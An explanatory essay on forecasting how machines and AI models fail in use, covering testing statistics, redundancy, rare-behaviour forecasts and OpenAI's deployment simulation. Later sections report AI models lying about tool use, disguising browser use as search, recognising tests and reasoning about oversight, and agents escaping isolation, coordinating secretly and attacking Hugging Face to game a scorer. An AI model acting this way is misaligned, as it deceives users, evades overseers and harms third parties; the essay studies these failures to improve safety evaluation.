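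Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because each release alone has too little data, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. Combining the miles is reasonable if a new version drives much like the old one. But Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and Parnas's point about discontinuity also applies, since a small change to a program can have a large effect.

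A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a machine was tested on and those it receives in use, and it can invalidate even a very long test. Ariane 5's reference unit had worked well on Ariane 4, but that record was little evidence of how it would perform on flights with five times the horizontal speed. Understanding AI describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car wasn't qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane. Over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Driving on surface streets couldn't have shown how often a car would stop like this on a freeway.

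Waymo's cars will keep meeting new conditions. In the summer of 2026, the company began driving a new type of car with a specialist on board, and announced plans for driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. New conditions can also be deliberate, since someone who wants a machine to fail will look for inputs that its designers didn't test.

Finally, the rule works only if testers notice every failure. If they miss half of them at random, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If they miss one kind of failure every time, the tests put no limit on how often it happens.

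### Starting with other evidence

Designers usually know something about a machine before they test it, and using that knowledge may reduce the number of tests they need. Bayesian statistics lets designers start with a probability based on earlier evidence and update it as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what to expect without any earlier evidence. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

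*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. A designer who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the program has a 50% chance of surviving a million only if they already believed this before testing.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, designers state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose that before testing they are 90% sure, perhaps because of a proof, that a program has no dangerous faults, but they make no claim about how often it would fail if it had any. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty program would pass the whole test.

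1. With probability 0.9, the program has no dangerous faults, so it passes.
2. With probability 0.1*q*, it is faulty but passes anyway.
3. With probability 0.1*q*(1 − *q*), it is faulty, passes, and then fails during a period of use as long as the test.

If the program passes, its chance of failing during that period of use is therefore

0.1*q*(1 − *q*) / (0.9 + 0.1*q*)

The designers don't know *q*, so they assume the worst case, about 0.49, which gives a 2.6% chance of failure. Without any earlier evidence, the chance would have been 50%.

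Designers with no earlier evidence about a program would need to run it for about 114,000 years without a failure to get the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in 10^9. If they started out 90% confident that it had no dangerous faults, they would need about 4,500 years, which is still too long for an airliner.

The 90% is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has produced *n* successful programs and no failures, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next program succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight successes, all with programs similar to the new one. A proof might be better evidence, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false.

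### Writing the program more than once

Designers can also have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output. Suppose there are three versions, and each gives a wrong output for one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two particular versions will both fail on a given input with probability 10^−12. There are three pairs, so the majority will be wrong for about 3 inputs in 10^12.

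This would save a great deal of testing. At one input per second, it takes about 35 days to show that a version fails on fewer than one input in a million. Showing directly that the whole system fails on fewer than 3 inputs in 10^12 would take about 32,000 years.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of them. The 27 versions form 351 pairs, so if the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. They failed together far more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

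Programmers who never speak to each other may still make similar mistakes, which can cause their versions of a program to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can also fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But any input on which one version fails must be hard, so the other version has a one in ten chance of failing on it too. The two versions therefore fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The second version still helps, because one version alone fails ten times as often as both together.

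To show that such coincidences are rare enough, tests would have to run for as long as a direct test of the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10^5 hours and fail together once in 10^7. Testers would have only about an 8% chance of seeing them fail together in 100 years. Designers who then assumed the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10^10 hours, more than 300 times too low.

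If designers pair a complex program with a very simple one, they don't have to estimate how often the two fail together. Suppose tests show that the complex program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and the designers are 99% sure that the simple backup has no faults. Both can fail only if the backup is faulty. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the complex program did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. This calculation assumes that a fault in the backup wouldn't be a sign that the complex program was worse than the tests suggested, but it might be if both teams worked from the same mistaken specification.

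## Forecasting how a finished AI model will behave in use

Developers may test a chatbot on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions a day. If it passes all 1,000 tests in a set, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 3 million failures in a billion requests. Counting passes and failures is therefore a poor way to predict rare but serious behaviour.

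Researchers have tried to improve forecasts of a model's behaviour by measuring how close it comes to misbehaving on each request, replaying real conversations through a new model before its release, and comparing what a task demands with what the model can do.

### Measuring near misses

A chatbot usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful behaviour, the model will almost certainly pass a single test, but a developer can use the probability to see how close it came to failing.

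Estimating the probability of a rare answer by repeatedly asking a model the same question can take tens of thousands of answers. A developer with full access to the model can instead calculate the probability of any specific sentence by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. If a harmful sentence has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the probability of the sentence is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

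Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues predict how high these will go in a larger set of queries by using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is roughly what you would expect from the worst of *n* queries. Their method assumes that for large *n*

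−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C*/*n*^*k*

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the test results. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *Q* shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% reach 10^−4. The forecast for 100,000 queries goes as follows:

1. For *n* = 100, −ln(10^−6) is 13.8. For *n* = 1,000, −ln(10^−4) is 9.2.
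2. The second number is two-thirds of the first, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *Q* by two-thirds.
3. For *n* = 10,000 this gives 6.14, and for *n* = 100,000 it gives 4.09.
4. *Q*(100,000) is therefore e^−4.09, or about 1.7%.

The developer would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though no query in the test produced it more than about once in 10,000 attempts. The logarithm matters because the probability rose a hundredfold between the first two points, and two more hundredfold rises would have given a forecast of 100%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest results instead of two points.

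### How accurate the rare-event forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. In one set of experiments, an AI system wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be.

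In another set, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot for a job such as sales or medical advice. They asked the model multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. They wanted to forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that option under any of the prompts.

| What they forecast | Average error | Forecasts that were too low |
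|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful information | Factor of about 50 | 34% |
| Worst system prompt, single questions | Factor of about 1.1 | 24% |
| Worst system prompt, groups of ten questions | Factor of about 1.3 | 22% |

The average error in the first row is large, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and a developer may not care whether the worst query succeeds once in a billion attempts or once in 50 billion. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The rest must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average (on a logarithmic scale) to bring the overall average to 50.

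The second row looks excellent partly because it includes easy cases. The average error was a factor of about 1.5 on questions where no tested prompt had pushed the probability of the misaligned option above one half. Developers most need forecasts for these questions, because the tests have not yet revealed a problem.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were usually too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results instead of just the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time on harmful information. The better method was still too low in about a third of those cases, so its forecasts can't be treated as upper limits.

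Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a large batch would contain the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the sentence. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast batches of up to 500,000, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

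Most of these experiments counted only one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from another Claude model and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but they covered at most 10,000 queries. Nobody has checked the method at billions of queries, because running that many to find the true result would cost too much.

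### Replaying yesterday's conversations

A different approach is to test the new model on what people actually ask. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.
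3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another AI system, the grader, count each known kind of misbehaviour. The rate in the simulation is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations and compare.

This method runs a copy of the machine first, with last month's inputs in place of next month's. The researchers tried it on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying to the user about having used a tool.

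The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers registered them publicly before looking at the results, whereas those for earlier models were retrospective. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had seen the model's rates.

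OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal, as these examples show (all per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
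|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, occurred 21 times as often as forecast.

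### Compared with what?

Simply forecasting that every rate will stay the same gives a median error of about 1.5 on the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, which is similar to the simulation's error. That forecast's worst miss was a factor of about five, compared with 21 for the simulation. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this forecast overall, but the results didn't support it.

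The simulation did better when the rate of misbehaviour changed substantially. For eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Forecasting these changes better is more useful to a developer than small improvements on rates that hardly change, though nobody knows before release which rates will change.

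OpenAI also compared the method with its usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. These figures cover only prohibited content, such as hate or sexual material, and pool three releases. Only four of the 13 changes come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, where the simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

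Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that subject, so the tests could not show a change in either direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the difficult prompts were right 16 times. A plausible reason for the gap is that the difficult prompts were deliberately chosen to be unusual. They can reveal what a model does under pressure, but its failure rate on them need not rise and fall with its failure rate in ordinary use.

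The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement. If it misses a third of lies about tools, it will probably do so in both, and the two rates will still agree. Agreement therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that either rate is correct.

To find out where the large errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. The inputs matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the worst errors remained. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a different system for generating replies, which they have since replaced, but they haven't yet shown that the change makes new forecasts more accurate.

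Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

### Agents that use tools

An agent may search the web, change files and send messages, so developers who want to replay its work safely need a stand-in for everything it could affect.

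Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of coding agents working for OpenAI's own employees. The second model could look at the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

They then showed an AI judge a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own earlier work in the simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

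This evidence is weaker than the evidence for chatbots. The judge was itself based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might detect differences that it missed. A realistic simulation can also give the wrong rate. The researchers used the method to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they did not compare those predictions with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The stand-in also has less information to use when a new agent takes a very different path from the old one, which a more capable agent is more likely to do.

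### Predicting success on a single task

Users often want to know whether a model will get their own task right. An average score is little help, just as a passenger couldn't use the shared average of the six imaginary self-driving systems to predict how a particular trip would go.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by how much it demands of a model. It defines 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other people's minds, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. An AI system rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, following written instructions that people can also apply. A further scale records how hard the answer is to guess, because multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

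A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model with an ability of 4 in logic but only 2 in social science gets a question that demands level 1 in logic and level 4 in social science. The model will probably fail, and its profile shows that weakness in social science is the likely reason. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models. Each program takes a question's ratings and gives the probability that its model will answer correctly.

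They scored these forecasts using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without being able to tell which questions it would get wrong.

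| Model | Familiar kinds of task | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On new benchmarks, the forecasts were better than those of a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. That model did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The method's predicted probabilities also typically differed from actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. It can therefore still predict roughly how many questions a model will get right, even when it is less able to predict which ones.

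The largest drops were for models such as o1 that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks had too few very hard questions to show where such models fail. Later models are more capable, so the same questions would reveal even fewer of their failures.

*Nature* published the study in 2026. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, claims in its article *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the earlier preprint's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and applies to familiar tasks.

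A company could use such forecasts to send a hard question to a stronger model or to a person. But these forecasts predict only whether a model can do a task. Predicting whether it will do something harmful would also require scales for its tendencies, which Zhou and colleagues propose adding.

### When use changes

All three methods assume that future requests will resemble those in the tests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when future requests differ. They drew the queries for testing and for checking the forecasts from the same source, but a real attacker who fails will try something else.

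OpenAI's simulation still worked well when users' requests changed between one GPT-5 model and the next. But these were similar models in the same product, so the results may not carry over to a model that can do something quite new. If a model suddenly becomes good at managing people's investments, users will start asking it to do that, but last month's conversations will contain few such requests.

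The sample also left out company accounts, employees' chats, conversations with attached files and anything sent by other companies' software. Even for the users it covered, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with one model than it changed between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time may explain part of this variation. The researchers checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against the two weeks starting a week after release, and a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong for the following month.

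### Behaviour nobody thought to count

Researchers have to specify a behaviour before they can forecast how often it will occur. Jones and colleagues chose their harmful sentences in advance, and the developers of persona vectors also have to choose a trait first.

OpenAI's method can partly detect behaviours nobody is tracking, because an automated search checks the simulated replies for anything new. Calculator hacking was one such behaviour when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran the search on a simulation of that model's release and found it. They conclude that the search would have caught it in advance. This is encouraging, but the test covered one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew was there. Even after the behaviour had been identified, they underestimated its rate by a factor of 21.

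For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers take this as evidence that no such behaviour occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the search detects any such behaviour that appears at least ten times.

Rare behaviour is even harder to predict. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing an example. In a billion conversations, the same failure would happen about 100 times.

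### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead if the machine detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This is a version of the problem with announced predictions, except that the machine responds to the test instead of the forecast.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

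A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The researchers therefore also examined the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. In tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims its developers don't share, it wrote that it was being tested for alignment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% in tests for cheating and 0.018% in real use. A broader measure counted any reasoning about how someone would oversee or score the work. Such reasoning appeared in 62% of cases in the scheming tests and 76% in the cheating tests, but 0.12% in real use.

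These figures come from one model, which newer ones have replaced, and a model may notice a test without behaving differently because of it. But they make it hard to trust a good result on a scheming test. Replayed conversations avoid most of the problem because they look like real use. They are less useful for finding out what a model would do in a rare and dangerous situation, since ordinary conversations seldom contain one. Developers have to invent such situations, and the model may again recognise that it is being tested.

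The measurements also depend on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was running the models with reduced safeguards and had designed controls to isolate them from the internet. The agents were supposed to work separately on their assigned problems, and OpenAI would then score the results.

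Instead, they got out and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack that agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised channel. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* cites the researchers' finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack.

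Forecasts based on single agents would have been a poor guide to those numbers. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, there would be an 11% chance that at least one did so and practically no chance that 700 did. But agents that share their findings aren't independent, because one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do. Deployment Simulation, as OpenAI described it in June, replays one conversation or one agent's work at a time.

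People disagreed about the agents' aim even afterwards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were only trying to solve the evaluation problem and had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. According to noze, METR concluded that they were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. As in Russell's cancer scenario, someone could have predicted the agents' goal without foreseeing the harm.

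One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her and called it "a major warning shot". But OpenAI had evidence that could have led it to expect trouble. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

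Such signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Still, it didn't take a new statistical method to predict that models which had already broken out of tests might do so again. As with Ariane 5, the information was available, but nobody used it to question an assumption that the whole set-up depended on.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It also claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, a similar attack by a released model would have been easier to stop, but this doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it.

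The independent investigation largely did not establish how the behaviour originated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had emerged in May. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.
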